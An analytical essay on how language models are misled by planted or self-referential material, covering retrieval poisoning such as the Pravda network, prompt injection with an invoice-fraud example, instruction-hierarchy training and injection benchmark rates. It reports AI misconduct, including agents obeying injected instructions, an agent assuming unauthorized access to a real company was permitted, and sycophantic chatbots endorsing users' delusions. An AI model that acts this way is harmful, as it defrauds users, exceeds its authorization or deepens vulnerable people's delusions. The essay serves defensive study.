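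The hypothesis fits Slocum and colleagues' findings that consistency with the described world helped and that the credibility of the named sources hardly mattered. The hypothesis may also explain why the belief in inverse cube gravity was brittle. The generated documents agreed with one another, but a model that fully accepted them would make bad predictions about the rest of physics. A false claim about an obscure golf decision conflicts with almost nothing else, so it can be consistent with both the fabricated documents and the model's other knowledge.

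Predictability can't explain everything, however, because a model could predict documents labeled as false just as well by learning what such documents tend to contain, without adopting their claims. In conversations, the instruction to pretend seems to have had roughly that effect, while the labels mostly did not. Krestnikov's models were all much smaller than commercial models, and he makes no claims about the larger ones. The evidence supports the narrow conclusion that next-token training has no reliable way to reject a false system that is consistent and common enough.

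### False documents that a search returns

A false document can affect a model's answer without changing the model, as long as the search returns it and the model relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that someone who could add texts to the collection a RAG system searches could steer the system's answer to a question of their choice. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which proposes a way to trace such texts, still includes two versions of PoisonedRAG among its five test attacks. The attacker knows how the search component works in one version and has no access to it in the other, as would normally be true of someone publishing pages on the open web.

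The best-known real case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. Early in 2025, the monitoring organization NewsGuard reported that the network was filling the internet with pro-Kremlin stories so that language models would use them. *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026) reports that the ten AI tools in NewsGuard's audit repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit covered models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. The network targeted web crawlers as well as search engines, so its pages could also have reached the tools through their training data.

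InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models to questions about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organization, which is under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the stories, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and it cited the foundation itself as a source.

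The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found a much higher rate. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. But the study deliberately chose data voids, topics that mainstream outlets have covered little or not at all, so its rates are weak evidence of how models answer ordinary questions. The two studies also used different models and scoring.

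Data voids probably matter more than the number of fake pages. When many independent outlets have covered a story, a search is likely to return some of their reports alongside the fakes. In a data void, every result may come from one network, so the results can agree as completely as ten documents by a single author.

Missing coverage can be evidence, like the silence of sources that examined the bridge. Suppose a story of official corruption has a prior credence of 0.05, and independent journalists would have covered it with probability 0.7 if it were true and certainly ignored it if it were false. Their silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and lowers the credence to about 0.016. Silence about a minor event in a remote village would be much weaker evidence.

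The language of a question can create a similar problem. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examines 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. An answer may cite such a source to refute it, so these rates don't measure how often the assistants repeated falsehoods. The rate did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources. A Russian-speaking voter may therefore get very different documents than a Latvian-speaking neighbor does, even if no one planted new pages for the election.

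In *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare*, Mukhina (2026) reports a warning from Ukraine's drone commander that Russia is flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles. The commander is a party to the war, and a count of articles would not show how often assistants retrieve them or treat them as true. Audits that record both the retrieved pages and the answers are better evidence of how the articles affect assistants.

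*Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models sometimes act on information they have just said they distrust, much as the models in Kawada and Kellis's puzzles adopted solutions they had rejected. Warnings had mixed results. A general instruction to be skeptical worked best for GPT-OSS-20B, widening the gap between its ratings of genuine and fabricated items. But even an unrelated message lowered a Gemma model's trust in genuine items more than its trust in fabricated ones, and messages that explained misinformation in advance made fabricated items seem more credible to Llama 3.1 8B.

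## Prompt injection and documents that certify themselves

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction or as authority. A fake news article in a search result only has to mislead a model, but injected text may also be meant to make it act. This difference matters more now that companies give models access to email, files and payments.

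Prompt injection, which developers usually treat as a security problem, is also a problem of evidence and authority. A model has to decide whose instructions to follow and whether to believe documents' claims about who wrote or approved them. Several planted documents can support each other on both points, but their agreement gives them no more authority than the channel they came through, whether that is a shared folder, a web search or the user's own messages.

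### Obeying a document and believing it

A model may follow an instruction that it should have treated as part of the text it was processing. For example, an assistant summarizing an email might forward the user's whole inbox because the email contained an instruction to do so. A model may also accept a document's claims about its own authority or accuracy, such as "this message is from the administrator" or "the attached log confirms it".

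Following a planted instruction and believing a planted claim are separate mistakes, and a model can make either one alone. Suppose a planted note claims that the finance director has approved a payment and tells the assistant to make it. If the assistant refuses but tells its user that the director has approved the payment, it has resisted the instruction but believed the false claim, and the user may then make the payment.

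Even a true document may lack authority. A supplier's genuine email is good evidence of where the supplier wants to be paid, but only the customer can authorize its assistant to send the money, however certain the assistant is that the email is real.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case that Anthropic reported from a cybersecurity evaluation. A Claude agent inferred that a real company was part of an authorized exercise because the company's name resembled that of the fictional target and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. These facts were consistent with each other, but neither meant that the company had given permission.

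### An invoice, an email and a policy note

Suppose a company's AI assistant prepares payments to suppliers. In a folder that outsiders can upload to, it finds three unverified files. The first is a $40,000 invoice from a regular supplier, with a new bank account number. The second is an email, apparently from the supplier, explaining that the old account has closed. The third is a note headed "Payment policy", which instructs staff to accept any change of account that the supplier confirms by email. The account number is the same throughout, and the email refers to the policy.

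If a model gave authority to any three files that agree, it would give authority to anyone who can upload to the folder. The policy note seems to supply the permission that the invoice and the email lack, but it came from the same place as they did.

Suppose nine in ten requests like this are genuine. A fraudster's files would agree on the account number just as a real supplier's would, so the agreement leaves the probability that the change is genuine at 0.9. At that probability, paying the invoice carries an expected loss of $4,000.

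Someone could phone the supplier, but the value of the call depends on where the phone number came from. If the change is genuine, the supplier's staff will confirm it with probability 0.95. A fraudster who put their own number on the invoice will always confirm it. A "yes" from that number therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and lowers the credence slightly, to 0.895. If the caller instead uses a number from last year's contract, the real supplier would wrongly confirm a fraudulent change with probability 0.01. A "yes" from that number has a likelihood ratio of 95, which raises the credence to 0.999 and cuts the expected loss to about $47.

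Confirmation from outside the folder could include:

- a call to the supplier on a number the company already had
- a digital signature that a separate program checks against a key the company obtained earlier
- an updated entry in the company's supplier records, if only authorized staff can edit them
- the actual payment policy, retrieved from the place where the finance department publishes it
- approval from an employee who has the power to give it, through a channel that outsiders can't write to

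The call, the signature and the supplier records help establish whose account it is, while the policy and the employee's approval help establish whether the assistant may pay into it. A reply from the address on the email or a fourth file from the same folder would not help establish either.

### Training models to rank instructions

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) was an early study of indirect prompt injection, in which the injected text arrives in a web page or other outside material instead of being typed by the user. It found that these injections could work in applications built on models, including a test search engine that used GPT-4.

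Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as their developer's instructions. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking text by its source, with the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and the results of tools such as web search. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranking ones. If it doesn't, the model should ignore it, or refuse to continue if it can't do the task otherwise.

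To teach this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Wallace and colleagues generated examples of both kinds. They trained the model to answer as if it had never seen instructions that conflicted with higher-ranking ones, and they treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore. The training improved by 63% the model's defense against attempts to extract its system message. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests.

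In one of their examples, a user asks whether a basketball team won, and the search returns an injected instruction alongside a page with the score. The model should ignore the instruction and report the score. The ranking determines which text the model should treat as instructions, but it doesn't help the model judge whether the score is correct.

Later work has refined the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a five-level hierarchy. OpenAI reports that further training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. The training may have made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

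### How often recent models obey injected instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish the results of injection tests on their own models. The figures below come from coverage of those results in VentureBeat, The Decoder, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
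|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.05% |
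| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

Both OpenAI models were far more vulnerable to injections in outside material than to those typed into the chat. The two kinds of test used different attacks, so the results are only roughly comparable. But an agent that works with email and web pages spends much of its time reading outside material, and a failure rate of about 3% matters if it meets many attacks.

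The risk of prompt injection can depend as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment but was easy to mislead through a graphical interface, where attackers eventually succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual figure was 78.6%, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others. A single average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular system.

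High scores may also partly reflect training on similar attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections generated by GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models, and GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI said its latest model scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection in developer tools and browsing. Unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such attacks, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI itself has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

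These tests mostly measure whether a model obeys injected instructions, and a model can get better at resisting those instructions without becoming more careful about claims of authority. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Yet it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

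### How readily models believe claims about a source

Claims about a source's standing can strongly affect a model's answers even without an instruction. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions that they had answered correctly. After a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer, seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers, although nothing supported the word "verified". The study also found that this deference to sources differs from the tendency to agree with users, so training a model to disagree with users who are wrong may not fix it.

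Citations have a less predictable effect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) attached real and invented citations to claims and tested seven models. The prestige of the cited publication made no difference. Invented citations made every model more likely to deny true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, the Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors when citations were attached, while Llama, Claude and GPT made fewer. So some models may have treated a citation as a reason for suspicion, which helped them reject false claims but also led them to reject true ones.

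*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were especially likely to accept a false claim if it appeared to be the official result of a lookup tool. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this further by asking Claude Opus 5 to give the color code of an invented item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis. The model never gave the wrong code when the only source was its own earlier statement, but it did so in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool's record. In a repeat four days later, that figure was 7 of 24.

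In a further study, however, the prompt announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when that code was in a tool result and in all 60 when it was in ordinary text. An instruction to consult a record may therefore matter more than the record's format.

Bronder also tried marking the tool's record as "unchecked", but the model still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. The label may have helped a little. Each version of the test included 12 more trials in which the record was correct, and the model could not tell these from the rest. Across all 36 trials, it used the record's code 25 times without the label and 18 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

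### Agents that read the same feed

Planted material can mislead models even if it contains no instructions, false statements or claims about its own authority. Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,090 rumors from six events discussed on Twitter, such as the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. For each rumor, a system built on GPT-4.1-mini selected and arranged truthful material about the event to make the rumor seem plausible, without presenting it as an established fact. A model then read the posts and reported its conclusions. The researchers showed it the rumor only after that, and asked whether the posts supported it.

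In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack on the *Charlie Hebdo* offices in Paris and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, but the posts did not establish the order of the deaths. In the Sydney case, a count of 13 people became a count of 13 hostages.

The researchers ran each of 14 models five times on every rumor. Twelve models accepted more than 65% of the rumors overall. The researchers then tried to correct the errors in two ways, first with a majority vote among the five runs and then with a judge, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that could read both the original feed and the five reports.

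| Final decision by | Rumors accepted, across groups of models |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five runs | 59.6–75.0% |
| Judge with the feed and all five reports | 57.7–69.5% |

Voting corrects errors only if most voters are usually right. Here each run usually accepted the rumor, so voting would have made matters worse if the runs had been independent. If five independent runs each accept a rumor with probability 0.7, a majority will accept it with probability 0.84. The actual rates with voting were lower and close to those of single runs, which suggests that the five runs tended to accept the same rumors, as one would expect from one model reading one feed. The judge had no independent evidence either. It could have noticed that the posts didn't establish the rumor, but it usually didn't.

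The models were mostly small or old by current standards (from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, Claude's Haiku series, Qwen2.5 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1), so newer models might do better. Some of the rumors were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was not always a factual error, but the posts did not establish that it was true.

Other results suggest that an influential post got much of its effect from how it fit with the posts around it. In six open-weight models, removing the single most influential post from a misleading feed reversed the verdict in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a post removed at random. But adding that post to ordinary reports of the same event did not consistently make the rumor more credible.

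Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that warned a model when a feed strongly suggested a claim but no single post established it. With this warning and a new option to answer "uncertain", four models became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. But the test contained 158 rumors and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the models did best on feeds with fictional names, and even there they scored only 68.3% to 76.8%. With the original names, the monitor found direct support for just 38.8% of the true claims. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the models becoming more cautious in general.

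None of these studies or injection benchmarks tested how much it matters whether planted documents corroborate one another. Hu and colleagues varied how they built the feed and how many posts it contained, but this also changed the content. A direct test could use the invoice folder to compare files that only give the same new account number with files that also cite and vouch for each other, keeping the length and instructions the same. It would need to record both whether the assistant paid and whether it told the user that someone had approved the change.

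### What a model can reasonably trust

A model can't distrust everything in its context. The context includes the developer's instructions and the user's question, and a model that needed proof of every sentence could not do any work. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could avoid prompt injection by never following lower-ranking instructions, but would then be much less useful.

Trust in a text should depend on its channel and on outside checks, and much less on what the text claims about itself. The software that runs the model can record which words the user typed and which came from a folder. Anyone who can upload a file can write "from the administrator" at the top, but they shouldn't be able to move the file into the administrator's channel. The software must label channels correctly, because models learn in training to give more weight to privileged ones. *When Context Gets Root*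 (2026) warns that mislabeled text can therefore gain influence it shouldn't have.

A model should also limit what it trusts each channel for. A user may be authorized to request a payment and still be wrong about the supplier's bank account. The model can use the upload folder to learn which invoices people have submitted, but it shouldn't rely on the folder for the company's payment policy.

A channel also deserves no more trust than the people and programs that can write to it. Bronder describes an agent that reads a half-finished discussion, concludes that a customer is on a company's enterprise plan, and saves this to its memory without checking. Four days later, a new session retrieves the note as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp, so the agent's own guess now looks like the result of a lookup. A memory system could reduce this risk by storing who or what made each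 claim and whether anyone had checked it, though Bronder's results with the "unchecked" label suggest that a model may give such labels too little weight.

An independent check worked much better. In a separate run of Bronder's color-code task, Opus 5 had a tool that could verify the code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code, even in the 96 where the planted record was false and the tool's result contradicted it. This was an easy case, because the prompt invited the model to use the tool and the tool always returned the right answer.

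## Conversations in which a user builds an elaborate world

In Bronder's example, an agent saved its own guess to memory and later retrieved it as a record. Something similar can happen in any long chat, because the model's own replies stay in its context. The user and the model can build up a self-referential set of documents this way, where the only support for a claim, or for the standing of its source, comes from other documents in the set.

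### Fifty statements and one kitchen scale

Suppose someone weighs a brass block on a kitchen scale, which reads 500 grams at noon and 499 at midnight. The user tells a chatbot that gravity must weaken at night. Over twenty turns, ten from each side, the conversation might develop like this:

1. The user proposes the theory and reports the two readings.
2. The model gives the theory a name and writes an equation with one adjustable constant, which it sets so that the equation yields a drop of 1 gram.
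3. The user points out that the equation predicts the midnight reading exactly, and asks what else it explains.
4. The model suggests that weaker gravity may be why many birds migrate at night.
5. The user cites the birds as further confirmation and asks for a summary in the style of a physics journal.
6. The model writes one, with an abstract and a section on evidence, and the user quotes it in later messages.

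If each of the user's messages contains two statements in favor of the theory and each reply contains three, the conversation ends with 50 such statements. They support and explain one another, so the set is very coherent. But all the information in them about gravity at night comes from the user's two readings. The equation matches the midnight reading because the model chose the constant to match it, and the model could have matched a different reading just as well. The model mentioned the birds because they fitted the theory, and it could have found something to fit almost any theory.

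Suppose a reasonable judge would start by giving this theory one chance in 100,000. The readings might be only three times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false, since a cheap scale can easily drift by a gram as a kitchen cools. The readings would therefore raise the theory's probability to about 3 in 100,000. Someone who treated ten of the 50 statements as independent reports of the same strength would raise it to 37%, and someone who counted all 50 would be practically certain that the theory is true.

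Stored memory can carry the theory into new conversations. If the chatbot saves the note "User discovered that gravity weakens at night", its next conversation with this user starts from that sentence, with no mention of the kitchen scale.

Some research suggests that memory makes models more agreeable in general. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini when the models were given a stored profile of the user. Llama 4 Scout responded to past conversations instead of profiles, and GPT-5.1 did not follow the pattern.

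*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how often models agreed with claims they should have corrected or qualified. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised this rate by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, but a long analytical text on other subjects slightly lowered it, so length alone does not explain the effect.

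A model's stated opinions can also change within one conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with each other for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When one model set out to persuade another, stated positions mostly shifted in the early rounds, while the actions the models chose kept changing as the conversation grew. These figures measure how easily the models changed position, and changing position on a moral dilemma after hearing arguments isn't necessarily a mistake.

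### Does the model want to please, or does it misjudge the evidence?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user beyond what the evidence supports. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, people like to hear that they are right, and the models learn to seek approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* proposes instead that sycophancy about facts occurs because models revise their answers in response to all kinds of claims in their context and give a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

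The researchers took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and attributed it to the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend the user had asked, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources.

The models changed their answers far more often in response to credible outside sources than in response to the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. If they had only been deferring to the user, they would have sided more often with the user.

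The models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. This could be social deference, or the models could have discounted the third party's opinion because it reached them secondhand, through remarks such as "I asked someone else". It may be reasonable to give hearsay a little less weight.

The researchers told the models that only a private grader would see some of their answers, in order to separate the user's role as a source from their role as an audience. The score always depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief had about the same effect whether or not the user would see the answer. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see each answer.

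This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to whoever was watching. But they could still have learned a habit of agreeing from approval in training and kept it when nobody was watching.

The evidence that human ratings teach such a habit is weaker than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences between pairs of answers. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. More worryingly, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points when users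 made mistaken claims about morality or relationships.

If sycophancy comes partly from misjudging evidence, reducing it may also make a model less willing to accept corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found this pattern in a further test, in which half the suggested answers were correct and the model's own answer was wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. Even when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less responsive to other sources.

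The two tendencies seem to depend on some of the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In small Llama and Qwen models, the researchers found 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers, about one in ten million of those they considered, and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users less and performed about as well on unrelated tasks, but they also became less likely to accept correct information from experts and textbooks. When the researchers searched again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they selected were the same.

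So factual sycophancy seems to be largely a misjudgment of evidence, whatever role approval played in producing it. This may not be true of flattery about a user's work or character, because the researchers found no consistent sign that those behaviors share a mechanism with factual sycophancy.

The experts and textbooks in these experiments were only words in a prompt. The user in the gravity conversation has a summary in the style of a journal, which sounds like even stronger support. The experiments did not test whether a user gains influence by citing the model's own earlier replies, but a model that responds to how well supported a claim sounds has little protection against such citations.

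### Spiraling with a perfectly rational user

The user may also treat the model's replies as evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modeled a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule about a claim that is either true or false. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picking each side with a probability equal to their credence in it.
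2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each one favors the true side with probability 0.6 and the false side with probability 0.4.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their credence, assuming that the chatbot always picks a real fact at random.

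Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π. In each conversation, the user starts out 50% sure of the falsehood and talks for 100 rounds. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes 99% sure. Each reply has an apparent likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so this happens once replies favoring the falsehood outnumber the others by 12, since 1.5^12 is about 130.

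A chatbot that was never sycophantic caused a spiral in fewer than 1% of conversations. An always sycophantic chatbot caused one in half of them, because it confirmed whichever opinion the user voiced first. Even when only 10% of a chatbot's replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random did less harm than a sycophantic one at every rate of sycophancy, so the harm comes partly from the loop between the user's opinion and the next reply.

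Forcing the chatbot to report only real facts reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. If the user voices the false opinion, the probability that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, compared with 0.4 for a fact picked at random. The chatbot can therefore mislead the user without inventing anything, as the propagandist did in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

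Warning the user helped much more. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but has to work out how often this one is sycophantic. Spirals became far rarer, though they were still significantly above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to ignore it. The chatbot that kept to real facts misled the warned user more than the one that invented them, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

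The paper's title makes the danger to a warned user sound greater than it is. A user who starts at 50% confidence, understands the chatbot's strategy and updates correctly becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The model's high rates come from users who wrongly assume they are seeing a fair sample of the facts. Real people may use a warning less well. According to Chandra and colleagues, two users in widely reported cases came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them and continued to spiral anyway.

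Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar result in a different way. They proved that if a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user proposes, the average credence in each hypothesis across many users does not change, because the replies only repeat the users' own opinions in the same proportions. But each user who keeps seeing examples of one hypothesis becomes more confident in it.

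In one experiment, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, a chatbot showed each person more examples.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
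| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. More people dropped out of the random condition, which may have affected its figures slightly. The task was also brief and nobody cared much about the answer, so it can't show how people change their minds about things that matter to them.

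### Tests with delusional users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, and they sometimes explained away evidence against those ideas. The 19 people aren't a representative sample, since they came forward because they had been harmed.

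Several of the same researchers then used these logs to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. A second model checked the replies for delusional behavior, such as endorsing the user's delusion or claiming to be conscious.

| Who wrote the reply | Replies with delusional behavior |
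|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

GPT-4o's original figure is much higher than its second result partly because the researchers had picked out the worst parts of the logs, so the second result is the fairer standard for judging newer models. GPT-5.4 improved on it considerably, but newer and larger models were not always better. Another 100 messages of history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how common that behavior was in the earlier replies.

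As a delusional conversation continues, some models become more careful while others become less safe. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same conversation with an invented user, Lee, who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Each model answered the same questions after seeing none of the conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116. GPT-4o's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no conversation to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores throughout and intervened more strongly when they had seen more. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that long contexts show whether a model takes earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate".

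The comparison covers only one conversation, usually with one answer per question. But it shows that models don't always adopt the user's world, even though the software presented the earlier replies to each model as its own.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of a mental health problem on day 3. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognized the problem but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot.

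*Lost in Delusion* (2026) also found that models can recognize a problem without acting on it. Two smaller models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, could identify a user's distress when asked directly, but rarely intervened once the user described that distress as part of a delusion.

Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these tests. Researchers also usually test models through interfaces built for programmers instead of the apps people use, a difference that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) set out to measure.

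### Do chatbots cause delusions?

In one of the best-known cases, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Chandra and colleagues, summarizing *The New York Times*'s reporting, write that within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote.

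Clinical reports often include possible causes other than the chatbot. Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but it attributes his mania to drugs. The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week when she reached the hospital.

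Illness can also come before the chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old whose doctors diagnosed psychosis before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have caused the original illness, though it may have made recovery harder. People also had delusions about technology long before chatbots. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin mentions radios, satellites and implanted chips, but adds that those technologies could not talk back.

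*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the condition. Nicholls and colleagues note OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of those users would have shown the signs anyway.

The evidence on narrower questions is better. Experiments that change only the conversation history show that it can cause a model to endorse a delusion. Batista and Griffiths's experiment shows that a chatbot's choice of examples affects how confident ordinary people become in a wrong answer. Both effects could plausibly worsen a delusion in someone already vulnerable, as Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. But these experiments can't show how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot.

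### Reasoning inside a world without believing in it

A model should generally believe what people say about their own lives. They know where they work, what they like and whether their head hurts, and they seldom have a reason to lie to a chatbot about it.

The user in the gravity conversation is a good witness to what the scale displayed, but a much poorer one to why. Similarly, when someone reports that an outside force is putting thoughts into their head, the report is strong evidence of a frightening experience, and possibly of illness, but hardly any evidence of an outside force. When Lee made a claim like this, GPT-4o called it a "fascinating development".

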